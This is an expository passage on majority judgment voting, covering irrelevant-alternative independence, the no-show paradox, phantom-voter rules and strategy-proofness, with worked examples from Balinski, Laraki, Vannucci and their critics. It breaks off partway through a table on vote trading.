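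A direct test would be to give half of a random sample a ballot that includes C and the other half a ballot without C, then compare the grades for A and B. Neither the Orsay experiment nor the OpinionWay poll did this. Skating judges announce their marks for each competitor before the later ones perform, which offers some protection because later competitors cannot change those marks. But voters in an election see the whole list before they grade anyone.

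### Do losing candidates leave useful information?

Variable-agenda independence is worth having only if the result between A and B should ignore how they did against other candidates. *In Elections, Irrelevant Alternatives Provide Relevant Data* (Darlington, 2017) argues that the result should take this into account, because a candidate who can no longer win may still be useful as a standard of comparison.

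Darlington imagines a league of three teams in which each pair plays nine games. A wins all nine against B, B wins all nine against C, and C beats A by five games to four. A has 13 wins, B has 9 and C has 5, so A looks like the champion. If the league suspends B and ignores its games, C takes the title by a single game. But B's eighteen games are no less informative about A and C after the suspension.

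To test the idea, Darlington simulated elections with voters and candidates as random points on a plane, where each axis stood for a political issue. Voters rated closer candidates higher, and the best candidate was the one nearest the average voter. Darlington kept only the elections in which the top two candidates under majority judgment both beat all the others by majority rule, then tested which method would pick the more central finalist. One method used only the finalists' results against the losing candidates, choosing the finalist with the larger average margin of victory over them.

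Darlington ran twelve versions of the simulation, each with a million elections of 100 voters. They varied the number of candidates (5, 10 or 20), whether voters rounded their ratings to whole numbers, and whether the ratings contained random errors. The method that used only results against losers picked the more central finalist more than half the time in eleven versions, with a high of 81%. When it disagreed with majority judgment, it was right more often than majority judgment in ten of the twelve versions. In the versions with both rounding and errors, which are closest to a real graded ballot, it was right in 60% to 63% of disagreements.

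These results show that losers can supply useful information, but independence explains only part of majority judgment's shortfall. A simple majority vote between the two finalists also ignores the losers, yet it did better than majority judgment in all twelve versions, so some of the shortfall must come from comparing medians. The method based on losers did better than the majority vote in only seven versions, including all six with random errors.

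Balinski and Laraki base their case for independence on a model in which grades already measure each candidate against a shared standard, so no comparison with a rival is needed. They call the changing orders in skating "completely unacceptable to spectators, competitors, and of course common sense". Their argument about grades answers the league example well, since games are the only evidence there and every game is a comparison. It works less well against the simulations, where voters rated each candidate separately and the losers' results still helped.

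The simulations, however, assume that the most central candidate is the right winner and that votes are imperfect evidence of who that is. Anyone who thinks the voters' grades themselves determine the right winner has nothing to estimate. Darlington also drew the losing candidates at random. In a real election, parties choose who stands, and if results against losers counted, a party could enter candidates whom its favourite would beat easily.

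### Voting before or after the agenda is fixed

Arrow's main argument for his condition was that it prevents agenda manipulation, in which someone changes the result by controlling which options people vote on. Stefano Vannucci's *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (2022) shows that whether we need the condition to prevent this depends on when people vote.

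In Vannucci's model, a separate procedure first settles which options are admissible. Voters then choose an agenda from these options and rank the options by preference, which they can do in two ways:

- in the parallel version, they rank every admissible option at the same time as they propose an agenda;
- in the sequential version, they fix the agenda first and then rank only the options on it.

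In the parallel version, the agenda cannot change the order of the options on it, whichever rule turns the rankings into a collective ranking. The rule ranks all the admissible options from the full ballots, and officials then cross out those that are not on the agenda. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, Borda's rule therefore ranks B above A even if the agenda contains only those two. In the sequential version, if C is left off the agenda, nobody ranks it and A beats B, so whoever sets the agenda can change the order of A and B.

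Arrow's condition comes back in the sequential version because, if A and B must always finish in the same order on a long agenda as on an agenda of their own, that order can depend only on how voters rank those two. Vannucci's definition of safety is slightly weaker, since it requires only that no voter clearly prefer one agenda's result to another's. Arrow's condition guarantees safety, and Vannucci proves that safety in turn requires a restricted form of the condition, which covers only ballots where the collective ranking matches some voter's own. Vannucci had called safety and Arrow's condition equivalent in an earlier version of the paper, *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and the Worth of Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (2022).

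Relying on Arrow's condition for safety severely restricts the choice of voting rule. Vannucci adds two very weak requirements: for any options A and B, some set of ballots ranks A at least as high as B, and no single voter has all the influence. The only rule that meets both of these and Arrow's condition declares all the options tied, whatever the ballots.

The parallel version allows much better rules, including some that treat all voters equally, adopt any ranking on which everyone agrees, and are strategy-proof for voters who want the collective ranking to be close to their own. But in some severe conflicts, such as majority cycles, these rules may declare two options tied even though every voter prefers the same one. Vannucci suggests treating such ties as a warning that the disagreement needs attention.

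Even Borda's rule is safe in the parallel version, so the protection comes entirely from the timing. Darlington had similarly observed that any voting system could satisfy independence if officials refused to recount after a withdrawal. One form of manipulation is still possible, because someone must decide which options are admissible. A party that gets several copies of its candidate onto that list can skew the result under Borda's rule, as before.

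Vannucci's theorems concern preference orders, so they do not cover majority judgment directly, but the distinction also applies to grades. If voters grade every admissible candidate before anyone fixes the agenda, they do not regrade the candidates afterwards. If the agenda comes first, majority judgment's ranking of A and B is independent of the other candidates only if voters would give A and B the same grades on any agenda.

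In an appendix to the paper, Vannucci says that majority judgment breaks Arrow's condition but typically meets an older one, which the mathematician Edward Huntington proposed in 1938 for scoring teams by their members' results. Arrow cited Huntington's condition as similar to his own, but it is much weaker because it assumes a common scale of grades. Vannucci's account agrees with the results above.

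The appendix also says that majority judgment satisfies Saari's intensity condition, which it describes as requiring the same result whenever each voter's difference in rank or score between A and B stays the same. The three-voter example shows that majority judgment fails this condition when the differences are in grades. It does satisfy the condition that the result stays the same whenever each voter's grades for A and B both stay the same.

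### Choosing between scientific theories

Arrow's theorem also applies outside elections, and majority judgment can avoid it there in the same way. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1977 that scientists judge theories by several criteria, including accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no single algorithm exists for combining them. In 2011 Samir Okasha treated the criteria as voters. If each criterion ranks the rival theories, Arrow's theorem rules out any acceptable way of combining the rankings.

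Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists grade each theory on each criterion instead. The independence condition is the variable-agenda one, so a scientist who has concluded that theory B is better than theory A should not switch to A just because a colleague mentions theory C. Boyer-Kassem carries over Balinski and Laraki's results to show that infinitely many methods meet this condition and the other basic ones, then singles out majority judgment by adding a requirement that limits the effect of mistaken grades on polarized pairs of theories.

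Boyer-Kassem imagines an astronomer around 1600 comparing the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus:

| | Accuracy | Consistency with accepted physics | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

Both theories have the majority grade Good. After we remove one Good from each, the lower remaining grade is Fair for Ptolemy and Bad for Copernicus, so Ptolemy wins. If the astronomer gives simplicity double weight by counting its grades twice, Ptolemy's majority grade drops to Fair while Copernicus's remains Good, so Copernicus wins.

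The method avoids Arrow's theorem here, as in elections, because the result depends on more than rankings. Suppose the astronomer, still giving the criteria equal weight, grades Copernicus Fair for consistency instead of Bad. Every criterion still orders the two theories as before, with Ptolemy ahead on consistency, but Copernicus now wins because its best grade is Very Good and Ptolemy's is Good. The choice can therefore depend on where the astronomer draws the line between Bad and Fair. The method also requires Good to mean the same for accuracy as for simplicity, and it is not obvious how anyone could check that.

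The premise about regrading is also questionable in science. An astronomer who learned of Kepler's elliptical orbits might well decide that neither older system deserved its grade for simplicity. Kepler's theory would then change the comparison between Ptolemy and Copernicus, even though it plays no part in how the method combines their grades.

A further difficulty appears when a whole community has to choose. We can first find each scientist's overall grade for a theory and then take the median across scientists, or first find the community's grade on each criterion and then take the median across criteria. In one of Boyer-Kassem's examples, three scientists grade theory A on three equally weighted criteria:

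| | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 | Scientist 3 | Median for the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Criterion 2 | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Criterion 3 | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Median for the scientist | Good | Good | Fair | |

The scientists' medians give theory A an overall grade of Good, and the criteria's medians give it Fair. Theory B has the same grades with rows and columns exchanged, so the scientists' medians give it Fair and the criteria's medians give it Good. The two methods rank the theories in opposite orders, although each method grades one theory independently of the other. Boyer-Kassem recommends starting with the scientists in most cases, because they may interpret the criteria differently. Starting with the criteria suits funding agencies, which can define the criteria for their reviewers and may want to give reasons for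 a decision.

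## The influence of indifferent and additional voters

Removing C cannot change the order of A and B under majority judgment if voters keep their other grades, but adding voters who see no difference between A and B can. Take three voters who grade (A, B) as (5,3), (2,3) and (1,2), and let two more join them:

| Electorate | A's grades | B's grades | Majority grades | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
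| The three voters | 5, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 2 | A 2, B 3 | B |
| Plus two who grade both candidates 5 | 5, 5, 5, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 3, 3, 2 | A 5, B 3 | A |
| Plus two who grade A 4 and B 5 | 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 3, 3, 2 | A 4, B 3 | A |

In the second row, two voters with no preference between the candidates cause A to win. In the third, two voters who prefer B cause B to lose an election that B would have won without them.

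Both results come from the gaps between the grades already cast. Two new grades above a candidate's median move the median one place up the list of grades. The next grade above A's 2 was a 5, so A's median can rise as far as the newcomers' grades allow, but the next grade above B's 3 was another 3, so B's median stays where it is. If the two indifferent voters had graded both candidates 0 instead of 5, the medians would have fallen to 1 and 2, and B would still have won. The result therefore depends on the level of a ballot's grades as well as the difference between them, which is also why majority judgment fails grade-difference independence.

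Adding up the grades avoids both effects. Each ballot changes A's lead over B by the points it gives A minus the points it gives B. The original three voters produce a tie at 8 points each. Adding two ballots of (5,5) keeps the tie, at 18 each, while adding two ballots of (4,5) instead puts B ahead by 18 to 16.

Someone who accepts Balinski and Laraki's view of grades can defend the second row. Three of the five voters now think A deserves a 5, and only two think B does, so the electorate's opinion of A really has become higher. The critic answers that the newcomers gave no reason to prefer A, and that the voters with a preference still favour B by two to one.

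Ballots that reject everyone can have the same effect. In an example on the campaign page *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, which argues for score voting, A has the grades 9, 6 and 1 and B has 9, 5 and 2. A wins with a median of 6 to B's 5. If a fourth voter gives both candidates 0, the lower middle grades are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. The Orsay ballot counted an unmarked candidate as rejected, so a voter who skipped both A and B could affect their order, unlike one who stayed at home. A Mathematical Association of America review of Balinski and Laraki's book also warned that replacing blanks with the lowest grade may change the outcome.

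### The no-show paradox

The no-show paradox occurs when voters get a worse result by voting honestly than by staying at home. A voting method satisfies the participation criterion if this can never happen. With two candidates, this means that adding a ballot that grades B above A never turns a win for B into a win for A.

A voter who grades B above B's median and A below A's median can only help B. But when both grades lie on the same side of the candidates' medians, as the 4 and 5 did in the example, the ballot can hurt the candidate the voter prefers. This can happen to voters who think highly of both candidates or poorly of both.

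One argument for majority judgment is that people who dislike both candidates can still express a preference, by grading one Poor and the other Inadequate. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, notes that the 2017 French presidential run-off between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen drew 5.5 million fewer valid votes than the first round. However, a ballot that gives both candidates low grades can cause the voter's preferred candidate to lose.

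The close result between Villepin and Bayrou in the OpinionWay poll of April 2011 shows how additional voters can reverse a ranking. Both candidates had the majority grade Acceptable. Out of every thousand voters, 401 graded Villepin above Acceptable and 393 below, while 379 graded Bayrou above and 359 below. Villepin ranked higher because the largest of these four numbers was the 401 who graded him above Acceptable. If ten more voters grade Villepin Poor and Bayrou Reject, the number below Acceptable rises to 403 for Villepin and 369 for Bayrou. The largest number is then the 403 who graded Villepin below Acceptable, so he drops behind Bayrou, even though all ten new voters prefer Villepin.

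### Why only adding points escapes

A related condition, join-consistency, requires that if two separate groups of voters each rank A above B, the combined electorate does too. Majority judgment fails this as well. In the third row of the opening table, the original voters elect B by 3 to 2, and the two newcomers on their own would elect B by 5 to 4, yet the five together elect A.

Balinski and Laraki answer that these groups never really agreed, because they gave the candidates different grades. They propose a different test, in which if two groups give a candidate the same majority grade, the combined electorate must give that grade too. Majority judgment passes this test because if more than half of each group thinks a candidate deserves at least Good, and at least half of each thinks the candidate deserves at most Good, the same is true of the combined electorate.

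In their 2010 book, they also consider graded methods that meet the conditions they adapted from May, including variable-agenda independence, and that respect large electorates, meaning that if A beats B in one group, enough copies of that group outweigh any other group. They prove that such a method is join-consistent only if it is a point-summing method, which assigns each grade a number of points and ranks candidates by their totals. Under similar technical conditions, a method that satisfies participation must also be point-summing.

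The argument is simplest on a continuous scale, where a tiny change in one grade cannot reverse a clear lead. Suppose a voter who grades A and B equally could turn a clear lead for B into a clear lead for A by voting. If we slightly raise that voter's grade for B, or lower the grade for A, A still leads. The voter now prefers B but has made B lose by voting, which violates participation. So a method that satisfies participation must ignore indifferent voters.

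If a method ignores voters who are indifferent between the two candidates being compared, it is join-consistent. Suppose A beats B in each of two groups, and let M be a candidate with B's grades from the first group and A's grades from the second. Everyone in the second group is indifferent between A and M, so the first group decides, and A beats M. Everyone in the first group is indifferent between M and B, so the second group decides, and M beats B. By transitivity, A beats B in the combined electorate.

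Under a join-consistent method, ballots offset one another at fixed rates. Suppose two voters who grade A Good and B Acceptable balance one who grades A Poor and B Good. Then 200 of the former balance 100 of the latter, however everyone else votes, and the step from Acceptable to Good is worth half the distance from Poor to Good. Similar comparisons determine how many points each grade is worth. Respect for large electorates keeps the rates finite. Without it, a method could compare the numbers of Excellents first and use Very Goods only to break ties, so that no number of Very Goods would make up for having one fewer Excellent.

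The points must rise with the grades, but they need not be evenly spaced. Macé's separability condition, which also requires a method to ignore indifferent voters, led to sums for the same reason. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (Kemm, 2023) cites a parallel result that, among ranked methods, only those that award points for places are consistent when groups of voters combine.

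### Losing to a candidate whom almost nobody prefers

The critics' most striking example is older than majority judgment. Rob Lanphier, who took part in online discussions of voting methods, devised it in 1998 against median ratings in general. It also works with six verbal grades:

| Voters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Excellent | Very Good |
| 1 | Acceptable | Good |
| 49 | Poor | Reject |

A's median is Acceptable and B's is Good, so B wins, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A. The no-show paradox appears here too. If one of the voters who graded A Excellent stays home, the lower middle grades become Poor for A and Reject for B, and A wins. Kemm describes the same pattern in a class of 21 pupils choosing between a high ropes course and a zoo. The zoo wins although all but one of the pupils prefer the ropes course, which would have won if one of its ten enthusiasts had been absent.

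Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure*, were early critics of such results, and Brams made the same criticism in a review of the 2010 book. Under majority judgment, every voter except one can strongly prefer every rival to the winner, however large the electorate. Under score voting with grades worth 5 down to 0 points, B cannot win if more than five-sixths of voters prefer A, because each voter who prefers A adds at least one point to A's lead and each voter who prefers B subtracts at most five.

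These examples need an electorate with almost nobody in the middle. In Lanphier's, a single voter determines both medians. The 2011 poll looked nothing like that: for each of the twelve candidates, at least 11.8% of voters chose the majority grade itself. The defenders of score voting offer a scenario loosely based on the American election of 2000 as a more realistic case:

| Voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
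|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 48 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

Nader wins with a median of 30 to Gore's 20 and Bush's 0, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer Gore to Nader. The numbers are invented and depend on very low marks for Gore from Nader's three supporters and all of Bush's supporters. But an electorate with two hostile camps and a small third group is plausible, and the median is least reliable when few voters are near the middle.

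The Borda Majority Count is a response to objections of this kind from researchers who accepted much of Balinski and Laraki's framework. Manzoor Zahid and Harrie de Swart kept the verbal ballot but gave each grade one point more than the grade below and added the points up, which makes their method a form of score voting. In 2009 Zahid offered this comparison, reproduced by the score-voting campaigners:

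| Grade | Share of A's grades | Share of B's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 9% | 4% |
| Very Good | 41% | 47% |
| Good | 50% | 3% |
| Mediocre | 0% | 5% |
| Poor | 0% | 12% |
| Unacceptable | 0% | 29% |

Majority judgment elects B, because 51% of voters grade B at least Very Good and only 50% grade A that high. Yet every voter grades A at least Good, while 46% grade B below Good. The Borda Majority Count elects A, with 359 points per hundred voters to B's 239. De Swart later became more sympathetic to majority judgment, and wrote the 2021 article to make its main results accessible.

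### The majority criterion

In Lanphier's example, majority judgment violates the usual majority criterion, since A loses although 98 of the 99 voters rank A first. Majority judgment offers a weaker guarantee, which is that a candidate wins if they are the only one to receive the top grade from a majority.

*Majority judgment and majority criterion* (Komatsu, 2025) uses the name "majority criterion" for a stricter condition, that no candidate should win if a majority prefers another. No method can meet it with three or more candidates, because a majority cycle would rule out everyone. Komatsu proves that majority judgment satisfies a weaker version, the "shuffling majority criterion". Any method that satisfies this version and a further condition on manipulation can choose only candidates with the highest median grade.

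As shown earlier, majority judgment agrees with majority rule when a pair is polarized. Redistributing each candidate's grades among the voters can always produce a polarized pair, so if a majority would prefer A to B under every redistribution, majority judgment must rank A higher. Lanphier's majority of 98 voters does not hold under every redistribution. If A's best grades are paired with B's worst, B leads by 50 votes to 49.

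Score voting fails the usual majority criterion too. In *The Paradox of Grading Systems*, Brams and Potthoff (2015) study elections where the candidate with the highest average grade differs from the one whom more voters grade higher. They find that this is surprisingly likely when voters have more than two grades, and that only approval voting rules it out. Approval voting does so because every voter who grades two candidates differently separates them by exactly one point.

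### Balinski and Laraki's replies

In *Judge: Don't Vote!*, Balinski and Laraki list nine properties they would like a voting method to have, and concede that majority judgment lacks two: it can reject the Condorcet winner, and it allows the no-show paradox. They write that "nothing is perfect" and that the question is which flaws matter.

One reply is that no voting method can both always elect the Condorcet winner and avoid the no-show paradox. The economist Hervé Moulin proved this in 1988 for elections with four or more candidates. Laraki therefore calls it unfair to criticize majority judgment for failing two incompatible criteria. This answers a critic who demands both, but majority judgment meets neither criterion, while score voting avoids the no-show paradox, so a supporter of score voting can give up the Condorcet criterion and still object to the paradox.

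Score voting satisfies participation, but Laraki argues that its drawbacks outweigh this advantage. Summing points requires an interval scale, favours centrists too strongly and, in Laraki's view, makes manipulation easier than any other method does. If exaggeration is common and the no-show paradox is rare, a method that limits exaggeration but allows the paradox may be the better choice.

Balinski and Laraki say that the paradox occurs less often in practice than an exact tie under ordinary majority voting. Their later article *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* calls the paradox "as a practical matter impossible". Laraki repeats the comparison with ties but gives no frequency. If a million voters each chose between two candidates by tossing a coin, an exact tie would occur about once in 1,250 elections.

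The comparison with ties is reasonable for a single voter, whose ballot can rarely change a large election, but it is less reassuring about groups. Turnout often rises or falls among thousands of people with similar opinions, and in the poll example an extra 1% of voters was enough to lower the candidate they preferred. How often that happens depends on how many races are close and how many voters grade both rivals on the same side of their medians, which the comparison does not measure.

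Using only three grades removes the paradox altogether, as Balinski and Laraki prove. Kemm gives a short proof using a score for each candidate. If a candidate has more positive than negative grades, the score is the number of positives. Otherwise it is minus the number of negatives. Only a positive grade can raise this score, and only a negative one can lower it. A new voter who prefers A to B cannot give B a positive grade or A a negative one, so B's score cannot rise and A's cannot fall. Ties need a similar argument.

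Indifferent voters can still decide the result. Suppose three voters grade (A, B) as (2,1), (0,1) and (0,0), so that B wins by a median of 1 to 0. If two more voters give both candidates a 2, A wins by 2 to 1. Three grades also give voters much less room to express their opinions than the six or seven that Balinski and Laraki think best for political elections.

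## Can a voter gain by misreporting a grade when the grade is what matters?

Some voters want each candidate to end up with the grade they think is right, whoever wins. Under majority judgment, these voters can never gain by misreporting a grade, although voters who care more about who wins sometimes can.

### Why honest grading is the best strategy

Suppose a voter thinks A deserves a 3 and gives A that grade. There are three possible results:

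- A's majority grade is 3, which is exactly what the voter wants.
- A's majority grade is higher, say 4. The voter would like to bring it down, but the 3 already lies below the median. Changing it to 0 leaves it on the same side, so the median stays at 4. Changing it to 5 could only push the median up.
- A's majority grade is lower, say 2. The 3 already lies above the median, so raising it does nothing, and lowering it could only push the median down.

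The argument also applies to the lower of two middle grades and to every other order function, such as the highest or second-highest grade. In each case, a voter whose grade is above the final grade can't raise it by grading higher, and a voter whose grade is below it can't lower it by grading lower.

The voter's preferences must be single-peaked, which means that if two final grades are both above or both below the voter's ideal grade, the voter prefers the closer one. The voter may still mind a grade that is too generous more than one that is too harsh.

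With an average, by contrast, a voter can gain by misreporting. Suppose the other four voters grade A 5, 4, 4 and 2. If our voter adds an honest 3, the average is 3.6, but a false 0 brings it down to exactly 3, the voter's honest grade. The median is 4 either way. Many sports juries drop the highest and lowest marks before averaging, but here that only weakens the incentive to lie. The average is then about 3.7 with the honest 3 and 3.3 with the false 0.

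This protection concerns the final grade a voter wants A to receive, which may differ from the grade the voter thinks A deserves. A partisan who wants A's grade to be as high as possible will choose Excellent regardless of A's merits. Balinski and Laraki consider single-peaked preferences reasonable for most judges but acknowledge that some have other motives, and mention a judge in the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Olympics.

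### Moulin's phantom voters

In 1980 Hervé Moulin described all the strategy-proof rules for choosing a point along a line, such as a tax rate or the location of a public building, when voters have single-peaked preferences. Every such rule that treats voters equally adds some fixed ballots to the real ones and takes the median of them all. Later writers called the fixed ballots phantom voters.

To see where the phantoms come from, consider a strategy-proof rule and a voter whose grade for A is below A's final grade. If this voter switches to 0, A's final grade stays the same. If it fell, some voter who really held the original opinion would gain by reporting 0. If it rose, a voter who really thought A deserved 0 would gain by reporting the original grade. For the same reasons, a voter whose grade is above A's final grade can switch to 5 without changing the result.

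The rule's results when every grade is 0 or 5 therefore determine its results for all other ballots. If the rule treats voters equally, only the number of 5s matters in these cases. With five voters, that number can be anything from zero to five, and the six final grades that result are the phantoms. For any other ballots, the final grade is the median of the five real grades and the six phantoms.

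| Rule for five voters | Phantom grades | Result for 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | Result for 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grade | 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Median | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Lowest grade | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Linear median | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Always 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

All five rules are strategy-proof in grading, since each takes the median of a list in which a voter controls one entry. Strategy-proofness alone cannot justify majority judgment, because even a rule that ignores the ballots is strategy-proof.

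The linear median, which spaces the phantoms evenly, is the most serious rival in the table. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, show that it is the only strategy-proof rule that is also proportional. When voters use only the two ends of the scale, a proportional rule sets the result by the share who chose each end, so two 5s and three 0s give a 2, the same as the average.

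In the last column of the table, the linear median of honest ballots also matches the average that would result if voters exaggerated. The three voters who think A deserves more than 3 would give it a 5, and the other two would give it a 0. The average would then be 3, and no voter could bring it closer to their own ideal.

Jennings and colleagues describe such rules with a grading curve, a function that determines where the phantoms stand for an electorate of any size. The linear median's curve is a straight line. A strategy-proof rule that treats voters equally may use a different curve for each size of electorate. They prove that such a rule uses the same curve for every size if and only if two groups that give a candidate the same final grade always give that grade when combined.

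Which rule gives the best grades depends on how we measure error. Balinski and Laraki prove that a middle grade minimizes the total distance between the final grade and the voters' own grades, if all voters measure distance in the same way. Jennings and colleagues measure error by the L2 norm, which uses squared distances and so gives more weight to large errors. By that measure, the linear median is the best strategy-proof rule when voters' ideal grades are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale.

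### What singles out the order functions

Balinski and Laraki nevertheless prove that the order functions are the only strategy-proof methods of grading. Their theorem excludes the linear median because it also requires a method to meet six conditions. Two of them, anonymity and neutrality, again require equal treatment of voters and of candidates. The other four are:

- Unanimity: if every voter gives a candidate the same grade, that is the final grade.
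- Monotonicity: raising some of a candidate's grades never lowers the final grade, and if every voter raises the candidate's grade, the final grade rises.
- Independence: a candidate's final grade depends only on that candidate's own grades.
- Continuity: on a continuous scale, small changes in the voters' grades cause only small changes in the final grade.

Together, the conditions other than continuity mean that the method applies one formula to each candidate's list of grades. The theorem also holds without continuity and on a finite scale.

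The linear median meets every condition except the second half of monotonicity. Suppose five voters give A the grades 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. With the phantoms 0 to 5 added, the median is 2. If every voter raises A's grade by one step, the grades become 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, but the final grade is still 2.

Any phantom strictly between the ends of the scale causes the same failure. Suppose the final grade is 2 when k voters give a 5 and the rest give a 0. The final grade must then also be 2 when those k voters give a 2 and the rest give a 1, and when the k voters give a 3 and the rest give a 2. Every voter gives A a higher grade in the third case than in the second, but the final grade is still 2.

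Monotonicity therefore requires every phantom to be at the top or bottom of the scale. Unanimity requires at least one at each end. If k phantoms are at the bottom and the rest at the top, the median of the full list is the k-th highest real grade, so the rule is an order function.

This is a fairly weak reason to reject the linear median, because order functions can also give the same result when almost everyone's opinion of a candidate improves. If five voters' grades change from 4, 4, 3, 1 and 1 to 5, 5, 3, 2 and 2, four voters have raised their grades, but the median stays at 3.

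There is a better reason when the grades are words. Laraki and Varloot (2023), in *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates*, note that order functions are the only rules of Moulin's kind that treat voters equally and always return a grade that some voter gave. The linear median can return a grade nobody chose, such as Acceptable when two voters choose Excellent and three choose Reject. It also depends on the distances between the words, and Balinski and Laraki doubt that the steps between grades are equal. This objection has little force for a numerical scale with meaningful distances.

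### Why the middle grade?

The highest and lowest grades are order functions too, so Balinski and Laraki need a further argument for the median. They consider voters who want to raise or lower a candidate's final grade, and count how many could succeed by changing their own grade.

Under an order function, which returns the k-th highest of n grades, at most k voters can lower the final grade: those who graded the candidate at least that high. At most n − k + 1 can raise it. The two numbers add up to n + 1 because only one voter can do both. Under the average, every voter can do both if no grade is at an end of the scale, so the total is 2n. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method meeting their six conditions has a lower worst-case total than the order functions.

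To choose among the order functions, they let λ be the probability that a voter wants to raise the grade, and 1 − λ the probability that the voter wants to lower it. For a rule f and a list of grades r, let μ⁺(f, r) be the number of voters who can raise the final grade and μ⁻(f, r) the number who can lower it. The worst-case chance of manipulation is

EM(f) = max over r and λ of [λ μ⁺(f, r) + (1 − λ) μ⁻(f, r)] / n.

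This is the chance that a randomly chosen voter wants to move the grade in a direction that the voter can move it, when both the grades and λ are as unfavourable as possible. The worst λ is always 0 or 1, so for an order function EM is the larger of k and n − k + 1, divided by n. With five voters:

| Final grade | Voters who can raise it | Voters who can lower it | Worst-case chance |
|---|---|---|---|
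| Highest | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| Second highest | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| Second lowest | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| Lowest | 1 | 5 | 100% |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 100% |

For an odd number of voters, the median's figure is (n + 1)/2n, which approaches one half as the electorate grows. For an even number, either of the two middle grades achieves the minimum, and so does their average, which Galton favoured. But the average is not strategy-proof in grading. If six voters grade A 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the middle grades are 4 and 2, and their average is 3. The voter who thinks A deserves a 4 can raise that average to 3.5 by reporting a 5.

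Using the median is a precaution for when nobody knows which way voters will push. If voters are equally likely to want to raise or lower the grade, then with five voters, every order function gives a voter a 60% chance of being able to move the final grade in the direction they want. If we know that 80% of voters want to raise grades, using the lowest grade reduces that chance to 36%, while the median leaves it at 60%. A contest whose judges all favour their own students might have reason to use a grade below the middle.

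EM also counts how many voters can move the grade, regardless of how far they can move it. If five voters grade A 5, 5, 0, 0 and 0, any one of the last three can lift the median from 0 to 5 by raising their grade to 5. The same change would lift the average by only one point. In a large electorate, however, a single voter can rarely move the median, because many voters usually share the median grade.

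### Grading several candidates at once

Voters grade several candidates and may care more about one candidate's grade than another's. Vannucci (2019), in *Majority judgment and strategy-proofness*, proves that majority judgment is still strategy-proof for voters who care about the whole list of final grades, as long as their preferences are single-peaked in a broad sense.

One list of final grades lies between two others if each candidate's grade in it lies between that candidate's grades in the other two. For example, if A and B's grades are written as a pair, (3, 2) lies between (5, 1) and (2, 4). A voter's preferences over lists are single-peaked if the voter likes any list between their ideal and another list at least as much as that other list. A voter whose ideal is (5, 1) must therefore like (3, 2) at least as much as (2, 4), but may rank (3, 1) and (5, 3) in either order because neither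 lies between the ideal and the other.

Honesty is the best strategy here because each candidate's majority grade depends only on that candidate's own grades. By the earlier argument, a false grade for A or B either leaves that candidate's final grade unchanged or moves it further from what the voter wants. So the honest result always lies between the voter's ideal and any result the voter could get by lying.

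Vannucci's theorem covers every rich domain of such preferences. Vannucci (2017), in *Symmetric Consequence Relations and Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation*, defines a domain as rich if, for any ideal list and any other list, it includes a voter with that ideal who likes only the lists between the two at least as much as the second. Such a voter would gain by misreporting if the honest result were not between the ideal list and the result of the misreport, so a strategy-proof rule must always keep the honest result between them.

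For an odd number of voters, Vannucci shows that computing majority grades is the only strategy-proof method on these domains that satisfies anonymity and bi-idempotence. Bi-idempotence requires that if every voter submits one of the same two lists, the result is one of those two lists. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2021), in *Strategy-Proof Aggregation*, describe it as a definite choice between the only two judgments that a completely polarized group puts forward.

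Suppose two voters grade (A, B) as (5, 0) and a third grades them (0, 5). The median gives (5, 0), the majority's list. Taking each candidate's highest grade would give (5, 5) and taking the lowest would give (0, 0), neither of which any voter proposed. With only one candidate, every order function would pass, because each returns a grade that some voter gave.

The proof first shows that strategy-proofness and bi-idempotence force the method to use the same kind of voting bloc for every grade and candidate. By anonymity, only the size of a bloc matters, so there is a fixed number k such that a candidate receives at least a given grade when at least k voters submit that grade or higher. If k voters submit (5, 0) and the other n − k submit (0, 5), A gets a 5, so B must not, and n − k must be smaller than k. If only k − 1 voters submit (5, 0) and the rest submit (0, 5), A does not get a 5, so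 B must, and n − k + 1 must be at least k. These conditions require n = 2k − 1, which makes n odd and the k-th highest grade the median.

With an even number of voters, majority judgment fails bi-idempotence. If one voter submits (5, 0) and another submits (0, 5), the lower middle grades are (0, 0).

Bi-idempotence also rules out compromise by assumption. If three voters submit (5, 0) and two submit (0, 5), the linear median gives (3, 2), which some people would consider a fairer summary of a divided jury than the majority's (5, 0). The theorem is therefore a reason to use the median only for those who think a divided jury should side with one group rather than compromise.

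### Deals between voters

Balinski and Laraki say that order functions are also proof against manipulation by groups, while Vannucci shows that majority judgment is not. The two claims are compatible because the first concerns only a single candidate's grade. If every member of a group wants candidate A's final grade to rise, they must all think A deserves more than the current median. Their honest grades are already above it, so raising them further doesn't change the median.

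With two candidates, voters can trade. In this example, voter 1 cares twice as much about B's final grade as about A's, and voter 2 cares twice as much about A's:

| | Honest A | Honest B | Agreed A | Agreed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
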